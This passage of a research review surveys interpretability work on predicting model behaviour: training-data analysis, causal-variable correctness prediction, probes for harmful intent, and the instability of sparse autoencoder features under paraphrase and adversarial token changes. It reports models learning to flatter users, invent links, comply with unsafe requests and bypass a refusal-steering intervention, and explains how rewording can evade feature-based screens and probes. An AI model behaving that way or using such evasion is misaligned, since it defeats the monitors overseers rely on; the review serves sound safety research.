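Most of these experiments use data that researchers designed to cause a particular failure. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used Dolci, a public dataset that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. Part of Dolci consists of pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the model favour responses like the chosen ones. Nobody had planted a failure in the data, so Bhalla and colleagues first had to find out what a model would learn from it.

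They ran a sparse autoencoder on the responses, grouped latents that tend to be active together, and checked which groups were more active in the chosen responses. A language model described each group, and people then read examples. These differences in activity predicted how the model's own responses would change after training, accounting for about 90% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.9). For behaviours that appear only with certain kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. These tests used prompts from the same dataset, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar prompts.

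The analysis revealed that some examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests confirmed that models refused fewer harmful requests after this training. The analysis showed the developers which failure to look for, which a gradient search cannot do. A language model might have found the same problem by reading the pairs, since the evidence is in the text.

Repair was harder than diagnosis. Bhalla and colleagues tried four approaches: filtering the data, steering activations during training, inoculation prompting, and changing the reward. The last replaces the reward r for a response with

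$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where s measures how strongly the response expresses an unwanted concept, according to a probe, a direction or a sparse autoencoder latent. All four reduced traits that the team had deliberately added to 5% of the data, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits.

On the real safety problem, changing the reward was the only method that worked fairly consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering to strengthen refusal had the side effect of reducing the refusal direction's influence on the trained model. Bhalla and colleagues think the model learned to bypass the intervention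 during training, much as in BLOCK-EM. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, since it reduced the pressure on the model to learn compliance.

In a test on formatting, the team also had difficulty changing one habit at a time. When they tried to reduce bold text or emoji, for example, every method changed other habits too. A linear probe for one habit often acted as a general detector of decorative style. Sparse autoencoder latents, the more interpretable features, had the advantage of being more specific. But they reduced the target habit less, probably because a concept like bold text is spread over several latents.

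The narrowest behaviours were the hardest to remove. According to the analysis, the model learned from the data to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links, nearly all invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. Even with the best intervention for each behaviour, only the invented links showed a statistically significant reduction. Filtering out the relevant examples did not stop the increase in questionable fan fiction, and the team found many more such examples in data from an earlier stage of training. The later data apparently strengthened a habit the model already had, so removing examples from that data did not remove the habit's cause.

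## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal mechanisms

Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions only on prompts from the dataset they had analysed. A harder test is to study a model on familiar inputs, predict something about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and compare those predictions with ones from methods that require no understanding of the model.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a model's internal mechanisms to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct. A probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones can rely on anything that happens to differ between them in the training set, and it will fail when that difference disappears. The researchers hypothesised that the features a model uses to reach its answers are a more reliable guide.

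### Finding a causal variable by swapping activations

The method starts with a guess about the steps the model takes to solve a task. In one task, the model has to answer whether a price lies between two bounds. The guess is that it checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, an intermediate value that helps determine the answer.

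Researchers use pairs of prompts to find where the model represents the lower-bound check. Suppose the first prompt is "Is $5 between $2 and $8?" and the second is "Is $3 between $4 and $9?" The correct answers are yes and no, and $3 fails only the lower-bound check. If the researchers copy the result of that check from the second prompt into the model while it processes the first, the model should answer no, even though the amount in its prompt is still $5.

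The result probably involves many neurons, so a program has to learn which directions in the activations to copy. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length one, the swap changes the first prompt's activation vector to

$$h_{\text{first}} + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{first}}).$$

This replaces only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. Training adjusts Q, but not the model, to maximize the number of swaps that produce the answer that the guessed steps imply.

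Huang and colleagues then use two methods to predict whether the model will answer correctly. In counterfactual simulation, they copy the variable from a new prompt into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If the model reached its new answer by the usual steps, the copied value should change the other answers in the expected way. The score is the share of swaps in which this happens, or a similar measure based on token probabilities. In value probing, they train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions, and use the classifier's confidence as the score. An activation vector that lies between two values, or far from all of them, suggests something has gone wrong.

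Neither method trains its predictor on wrong answers, which is an advantage when failures are rare. But both rely on detecting a breakdown of the usual mechanism. If the model computes a wrong value and then uses it in the usual way, the swap results will still be consistent with its answer, so such errors should be hard to detect with counterfactual simulation.

### Scores on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3 8B. For each task, they altered the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but should not matter to someone who understood the task. They then tested each method on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

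The table shows one alteration for each of the five tasks, with the score on familiar prompts followed by the score on altered ones. The confidence scores come from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, and the ordinary probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. Where a method has several versions, the table gives the best.

| Task and alteration | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Same probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
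|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within bounds? New currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Find the unrepeated name. Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Name a city's country. New prompt language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.895 → 0.910 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam. Misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
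| Don't discuss Harry Potter. Reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.940 → 0.650 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe was often as good as counterfactual simulation. After the currency changed, the probe did no better than the model's own confidence, while counterfactual simulation got only slightly worse. Across all ten alterations, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods, and it did best on eight. Its advantage grew with the size of the change. When the example cities in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

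Knowing where to put a probe explains only some of this gain. In the last two tasks, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so the two probes score almost the same. Value probing was also inconsistent, scoring 0.777 after the currency change but only 0.611 on the Chinese names. The rest of the gain comes from the swaps and from knowing what answer each swap should produce. In the price task, a version of counterfactual simulation that used only token probabilities, without extracting the yes or no from the model's text, scored 0.624 after the currency change. A developer therefore needs a good account of the task as well as of the model, and few of the tasks people give a chatbot have such an account.

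### The same methods on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, in one word, whether each was correct. These judgments had a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74%, so knowing which ones to trust would help.

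For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods still worked fairly well when the programming language changed. Value probing scored 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. It matched counterfactual simulation, which needs 16 extra model runs per program. When Campos and colleagues replaced the six learned directions with random sets of six, value probing scored 0.48 to 0.61 instead of 0.70 to 0.75, so the choice of directions mattered.

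For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. In some layers, swapping the learned directions changed the judgment as intended more than 90% of the time, yet value probing on those directions did no better than on random ones. Directions can therefore control a decision without indicating whether it is right. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in early layers, and suggested that a model easily computes some variables whether or not it answers correctly.

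The methods failed on a larger change, from programming puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries. On those tasks, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Even when only the language changed, most of the advantage came from recognising problems on which the model's judgment was unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, the trained methods scored only about 0.62. A developer could use them to choose which problems need proper testing, but they are poor at identifying which individual judgments are wrong.

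### Predicting a rule before seeing the input

All of these methods run the model on the unfamiliar input before predicting anything about it, so they can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify a problematic kind of input before someone submits it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tried this harder kind of prediction by examining models only on familiar data.

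Li and colleagues trained 270 very small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Either of two rules would classify every training example correctly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis in the wrong order, such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six models accepted every such string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the others fell in between or used a cruder rule.

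Attention heads control how much information one position takes from each earlier position. In some models, a head distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which is where a string breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues guessed that models with such a head would follow the rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The head was present in 68% of the models that did so.

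This method does forecast behaviour from internals, but simpler information did about as well. For new models trained with familiar settings, the presence of the head predicted behaviour with an AUROC of 0.85, while the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. The head was more useful for models trained with new settings, where it scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54, close to chance. For those models, a standard classifier using general statistics about attention, and nothing specific to nesting, scored 0.75. However, that classifier has to be trained on other models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar strings is already known, whereas people could work out the rule about heads by thinking about the task.

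The second experiment used 79 larger models that turned statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main clause's "does" to the front instead of the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Of the models with a head that focused on the main clause's verb in familiar sentences, 76% mostly did this correctly. The published figures imply that about 40% of the models without the head did too, so this head was a much weaker predictor.

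When Li and colleagues disabled these heads' attention patterns, the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences changed by less than one percentage point on average. The models therefore didn't depend on the pattern, even though it predicted the rule. Perhaps training that produces the rule also tends to produce the pattern.

In the parenthesis models, removing the pattern of one type of head made models follow the nesting rule more closely. But Li and colleagues classified those heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The predictions were based on heads found on familiar strings, and disabling those tended to make models follow the rule less closely. The question-formation models are therefore a clearer example of heads that predict behaviour without causing it.

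*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that researchers often make causal claims their evidence doesn't support, and then find that a circuit which worked on the test set is unreliable elsewhere. Li and colleagues would reply that causal tests on familiar data can also mislead. Flattening all attention in the parenthesis models reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings.

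The two kinds of evidence suit different situations, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. Finding a correlation between a head and a rule requires many similarly trained models, including some whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs is already known. A developer with only one very large model has to find out how that model works, as Huang and colleagues did. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests using predictions from internals to write new tests for a particular model, much as Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit. Even an imperfect explanation can be useful for this, because running the test shows whether the prediction was right.

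### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that linear probes on all of a model's activations did better on unfamiliar inputs than probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe on all the activations can pick up many small accidental differences between its training examples, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

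One study trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user's request had harmful intent. The training data included harmful requests with jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The unfamiliar test set contained 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests about dangerous text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

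An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder latent could fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that sparse autoencoders discard information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who checked only familiar prompts would have thought that the reconstructions kept almost all the relevant information.

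Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help much. The autoencoder may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely or lack some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that limiting the probe to a few latents does not make it more likely to rely on the real ones. They suspect a mixture of these. This experiment and other disappointing results led the team to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

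The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks separated the training classes suspiciously well, because only the harmless data contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training any probes, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. Across many datasets, sparse autoencoder probes sometimes performed better than ordinary methods, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

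In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence about how well autoencoders represent concepts. Marks proposed instead that people inspect the latents and choose which ones a probe may use, to test whether human understanding helps. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. The experiment is good evidence against using these autoencoders as automatic detectors, but it didn't test whether people could improve a probe by understanding the latents. The linear probe doesn't support the claim that understanding internal mechanisms helps predict behaviour either, because it works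 as a classifier whether or not anyone knows what its direction means.

Linear probes are not always this robust. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests that were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data but 0% to 42% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. Some of the drop may come from the threshold for flagging a request, which doesn't affect AUROC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't transfer to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

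The threshold can't explain everything, though. The worst probe in *False Sense of Security* flagged none of the harmful requests in one set but about 10% of ordinary harmless ones, so it scored those harmless requests higher than every harmful one in the set. Perhaps Smith and colleagues did much better because their training data included disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, which would make data more important than interpretability here.

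Sparse autoencoder features may be better at showing when an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used them for this, and removing some of the directions it found made a model more resistant to harmful adversarial inputs without reducing its general reasoning ability.

### Wrong answers, rare harmful acts and adversaries

Predicting wrong answers is different from predicting catastrophic behaviour, because wrong answers are common and researchers can check them against a known right answer. The probes for harmful intent don't predict the model's behaviour, since a request is harmful whether the model refuses or complies. One commenter on the DeepMind post made this point and suggested predicting the model's own refusals instead.

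The Harry Potter task comes closest, because the model fails it by disobeying an instruction not to discuss the books. When Huang and colleagues reworded the request, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 and confidence scored 0.739, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The model disobeyed 8% of the time on the reworded prompts, so even these failures were far from rare.

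A predictor that scores well on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a predictor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers. On a test set with equal numbers of each, nine in ten of its alarms are correct. But over a billion uses of the model that fails once in ten million uses, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 100 million false alarms, more than a million for each failure caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but most of Huang and colleagues' test sets contained only 512 correct answers. That is far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a million, so those test sets can't be used to estimate how many failures the predictor would still catch at that rate.

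These test inputs were also less adversarial than a determined attacker's would be. Huang and colleagues chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy, and Smith and colleagues used jailbreaks that people had designed to fool models, but neither team searched for inputs that would fool the predictor itself. Li and colleagues sampled their parenthesis strings at random from those on which the two rules disagree. All these scores are therefore averages over test sets that researchers chose in advance, so they are weak evidence about the maximum loss.

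*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, does include adaptive red teaming, in which testers adjust their attacks to the defence. It found that existing probes for cyberattack requests performed poorly on long inputs, and it developed new designs that handled them better. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, its main commercial model. Combining the probes, which read the model's internals, with a black-box check by a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy with little compute.

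*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that sets a harder test of correctness prediction. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether it will also solve variants designed to mislead it. They may use the model's activations, its output probabilities or both. In early trials, where guessing would be right half the time, a probe on the activations was 58% accurate, with a spread of 7.5 points across test splits. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning was 69% accurate, with a spread of 10 points. The organisers scheduled the workshop on the final results for December 2026.

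## How paraphrases change sparse autoencoder explanations

Anyone who predicts a model's behaviour from its internals assumes that the explanation stays accurate when the input changes, and an attacker can exploit that assumption. Suppose a company blocks a request when the most active sparse autoencoder features in its model concern dangerous biology. If an attacker rewords the request so that these features are no longer among the most active, but the model still understands it, the screen fails.

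Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far such lists can change, using published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They call both tools interpretable replacement networks, because people read explanations off them instead of off the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such an explanation describes the replacement, and applies to the model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

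### Comparing lists of active features

Ladner and Althoff took the 20 most active features before and after a change to the input, and compared the two lists with the Jaccard index. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two lists of 20 features that share 15 contain 25 different features, so J is 15/25, or 0.6. If they share only 10, J is 10/30, or about 0.33.

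The researchers took test sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word with many meanings in each, and paraphrased only the text before it, since later words can't affect these models' activations at the target. The smallest paraphrase replaced one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The next level replaced every content word before the target, and at the highest level a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target word. The table gives the overlap at each model's worst layer.

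| Model and replacement | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
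| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, a score of 0.27 means that the lists shared eight or nine features, and 0.05 means about two. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable, with about 11 shared features even after a full rephrasing, but in both Gemma models the sparse autoencoders were more stable than the transcoders. Averages over all layers were higher than these worst cases, at 0.37 to 0.79 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 to 0.54 after a full rephrasing.

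These scores come from a search for the worst case, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the activations at the target word. They then took the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, which defines a box containing all the recorded activations. Even two activation vectors define a box with 2⁷⁶⁸ corners if they differ in all of GPT-2's 768 coordinates. Ladner and Althoff used a gradient search to look for the point in the box with the least overlap, which need not correspond to any sentence.

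This lets the search change features a lot because, as in the toy networks with superposition, many small shifts add up when they all push in the same direction. Across 768 coordinates, such shifts can change a feature up to about 28 times as much as shifts with random signs typically would.

The paper's opening example has this limitation too. It uses a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online, and the paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody". On the original question, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, including mould growth and cellular processes. At the point the search found, all four had dropped out of the top eight, and only three of the original eight remained. But the search was set up to find a point that suppressed those four features, so the example doesn't show that typing "somebody" would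 fool an auditor.

An overlap score also needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used the same index to compare circuits before and after a rewording of the instructions. In one case, the overlap was 74.9%. Circuits traced on two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so the rewording changed the circuits no more than the choice of data did. Ladner and Althoff's scores have no comparable baseline.

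### Ordinary synonyms and chosen tokens

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) ran tests with real text on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To compare two texts, they listed the most active features for each, making the lists about as long as the number of active features, and measured the share of features that the lists had in common.

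To test the effect of harmless rewording, the researchers had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the features stayed on the list, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers also tracked a few individual features that were among the most or least active on each text, and no synonym switched any of these on or off.

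The results were very different when a search chose the replacement token. On harmful instructions given to Gemma 2 9B, changing one token left only 20% to 30% of the original features on the list. The search could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted. A developer who tested an autoencoder only with synonyms would conclude that its strongest features are stable, even though an attacker could displace most of them by changing one token. Explanations, like loss, can therefore be much worse in the worst case than on average.

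Some of the change may have been correct, because the tokens the search chose were often out of place. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", for example, it replaced "Depot" with a term from app programming, and a good list of features should reflect that.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's own representation had changed as much. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of examples the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than two. The model apparently still represented the broad concept when most of the feature list had changed, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder. Finer details of the representation may still have changed. The attacks also weren't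 designed to fool the probes, so the result doesn't show that probes would withstand attacks that were.

### Features near the cutoff

Some of the instability comes from how autoencoders select active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the others to zero, so a feature just above the cutoff can drop out even when its score hardly changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens under paraphrase. In one GPT-2 example with k = 128, a feature ranked 128th fell to 155th and dropped out, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content. Among the features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

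When Huang, Jiang and colleagues raised k, the number of features that can be active at once, from 32 to 128, the autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately, but the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. A developer who chose k by reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, would therefore pick the autoencoder with less reliable rare features. Making the dictionary wider at a fixed k had little effect on how often rare features survived.

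"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The researchers left out anything rarer because they had too little data to measure it. A feature that matters on one prompt in ten million is far outside this range. Common features nearly always survived paraphrasing, so the trend gives no reason to expect such a rare feature to be stable.

A top-20 list also has a cutoff, so some of the low scores in Ladner and Althoff's table may come from features dropping from 20th place to 25th. Such small drops can hardly explain a score of 0.05, which requires nearly the whole list to change.

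A feature with a clear label can still have this problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with high interpretability scores, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, and 23 failed on at least 80%. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did, compared with 83% of texts that really had activated it.

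About 6% of the features that looked easiest to interpret responded to half or less of what their labels suggest. People label a feature by reading texts that activate it, so they can't see what it misses. The share may be higher among rare features, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature if they found fewer than 15 examples of it in two million tokens.

### Bounding the gap between model and replacement

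A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better one may exist. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification to bound how far a replacement can differ from the model. Overlap between feature lists alone can't show that a replacement matches the model, because one that always activated the same 20 harmless features would have a perfect Jaccard index of 1 without explaining anything.

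For a sparse autoencoder, the error at an activation vector h is the difference between h and its reconstruction. For a transcoder, it is the difference between the real layer's output and the transcoder's. If d(h) is this difference and H is the box around a sentence's paraphrases, the faithfulness gap is the largest error in any coordinate at any point in the box:

$$\delta^* = \max_{h\in H}\,\|d(h)\|_\infty.$$

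Calculating δ* exactly is impractical, so Ladner and Althoff find lower and upper bounds for it. A gradient search finds a point with a large error, and that error is the lower bound.

For the upper bound, a verifier passes the whole box through the model's layer and the replacement together. If the box has centre c and extends εᵢ either way in coordinate i, a feature with weights w and bias b has a score, before its activation function, in the range

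$$w\cdot c + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Linear steps like this one are easy to bound. A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line plus a margin of error wide enough to cover the ReLU over the whole range. The final set then contains every difference that can occur in the box, and usually some that can't. If the whole set lies within ±δ in every coordinate, no point in the box has an error above δ. The program repeats this check with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove.

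The score ranges also show which features an attacker cannot remove from the original top-20 list. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score. If s features pass this test, the Jaccard index is at least s/(40 − s) everywhere in the box.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical gap was below 1, similar to how far the model's own activations moved under attack. The gap was much larger in later layers. The lower bound rose along with the upper bound, so the verifier's imprecision doesn't explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully.

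These guarantees hold for one layer at a time. The verifier can't yet compute useful bounds for a set of paraphrases through a whole model, because the margins of error grow at each step until the bounds are too loose. So the box at each layer comes from sampled paraphrases, and an unsampled paraphrase may fall outside it. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's box to contain everything that can come out of the previous layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this.

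### Retraining the replacement

Ladner and Althoff next trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to be easier to verify by penalizing the size of the set of errors that the verifier computes. This reduced the certified gap by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with 14 active features on the original sentences instead of 74.

Even after retraining, the median certified gap was about 50, which is large given that the box around a typical test sentence extended only about 0.7 in its widest coordinate. Retraining also made the autoencoder a worse copy of the model at points very close to the original sentence. It raised the median certified gap from 11 to 30 in a box extending 0.01 in every coordinate, but lowered it from 320 to 95 in a box ten times as wide. Adversarial training of image classifiers involves a similar tradeoff when it reduces their accuracy on clean images.

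Feature lists benefited much less. Only two or three of the original top 20 features were provably kept, so the guaranteed minimum Jaccard index is at most about 0.08. More features may actually have been kept, because the test assumes that all rival features reach their maximum scores at the same point, which may be impossible. Since only 14 features were active on average, many top-20 lists presumably also included inactive ones, and there is little reason to expect those to keep their places.

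Ladner and Althoff think the explanations changed partly because the model itself processed the paraphrases differently. GPT-2's most likely next token changed for 21% of the smallest paraphrases. If its computation really changed, a faithful explanation should have changed too.

This is a reasonable objection to attributing all the changes in the explanations to the replacement, but the 21% figure doesn't show how much the replacement contributes. Some of those changes in the top prediction may have been correct, since the best next word can depend on the exact wording. The top prediction stayed the same on the other 79% of paraphrases, but the internals could have changed there too. Comparing feature overlap separately for the two groups would help. The probe results from Li, Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the replacement causes a good part of the changes in the explanations, but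 those results come from larger models and other autoencoders.

### Training for more reliable features

Other researchers have tried to make features more reliable without offering a proof. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one is active. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because an algebra feature already covers it. An auditor who watched only the mathematics feature would miss the text.

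Narayanaswamy and colleagues' method replaces a random 30% of tokens with "..." while the autoencoder trains, to break up words that usually occur together. It reduced absorption when the autoencoder could use only 20 features at a time. On a score where 100 is best, Pythia-160M improved from 86.1 to 88.5 and Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6. When the autoencoder could use more features, there was less absorption to remove, and the gains were small or absent. Probes built on the features also did slightly better on eight out-of-distribution datasets, by 1.5% and 2.4%, but still did worse than probes on the raw activations. The researchers did not test paraphrases or adversaries.

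Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead trained the autoencoder on paraphrases. They penalised it when a feature active on the original text did not rank clearly above its closest competing features on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% with little loss of reconstruction accuracy, but it made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B.

A developer may also be able to anticipate some of the changes. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in several ways and compared the features in 27 autoencoders on eight models. Adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper moved features more than small edits to words or punctuation, which is a concern because many jailbreaks add context to a request. But the features they selected for moving in one direction on some versions moved the same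 way on new versions 95% of the time.

They used this to predict when a safety classifier built on the features would repeatedly fail on altered prompts. The classifier's confidence on the original prompt predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.901 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the recurring movements raised the scores to 0.935 and 0.958. But the new versions of the prompts used the same kinds of alteration as the old ones, and an attacker could invent another kind.

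### Consequences for the four claims

Unstable features weaken the prediction claim most when someone acts directly on a feature list, as the screening company would. They matter less when researchers use an explanation only to decide what to test, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket circuit.

A developer might repair a model by targeting a harmful feature, then confirm the repair by checking that the feature no longer activates. But the feature may have failed to activate on half of the relevant texts even before the repair.

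Ladner and Althoff's method is real progress on the guarantee claim because it can prove a limit on how wrong an explanation can be over a stated set of activations. But these sets are still tiny compared with all possible text, and a bound on the explanation's error is not yet a bound on the model's behaviour. They also acknowledge that a faithful replacement may have no feature for something dangerous, although a gap that stays large despite training would be a warning that features are missing.

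How much this instability supports the shared-cause claim depends on how much of it comes from the model. If GPT-2's own fragility makes its feature lists change, then fragile models are harder to explain because they are fragile, which gives the claim some support. If the autoencoder is at fault, the lists are little evidence about the model's robustness. An autoencoder can also make a model more robust without anyone reading its features. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that passing a model's activations through an autoencoder cut the median success rate of one type of jailbreak from 55% to 19%.

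## Proofs and probability estimates for worst-case behaviour

The guarantee claim requires a limit on what the whole model does on every input, so certificates for single layers are not enough. Running the model on every input would show whether such a limit holds, but this is feasible only for tiny models. Researchers hope that understanding a model will let them reach the same conclusion with much less checking.

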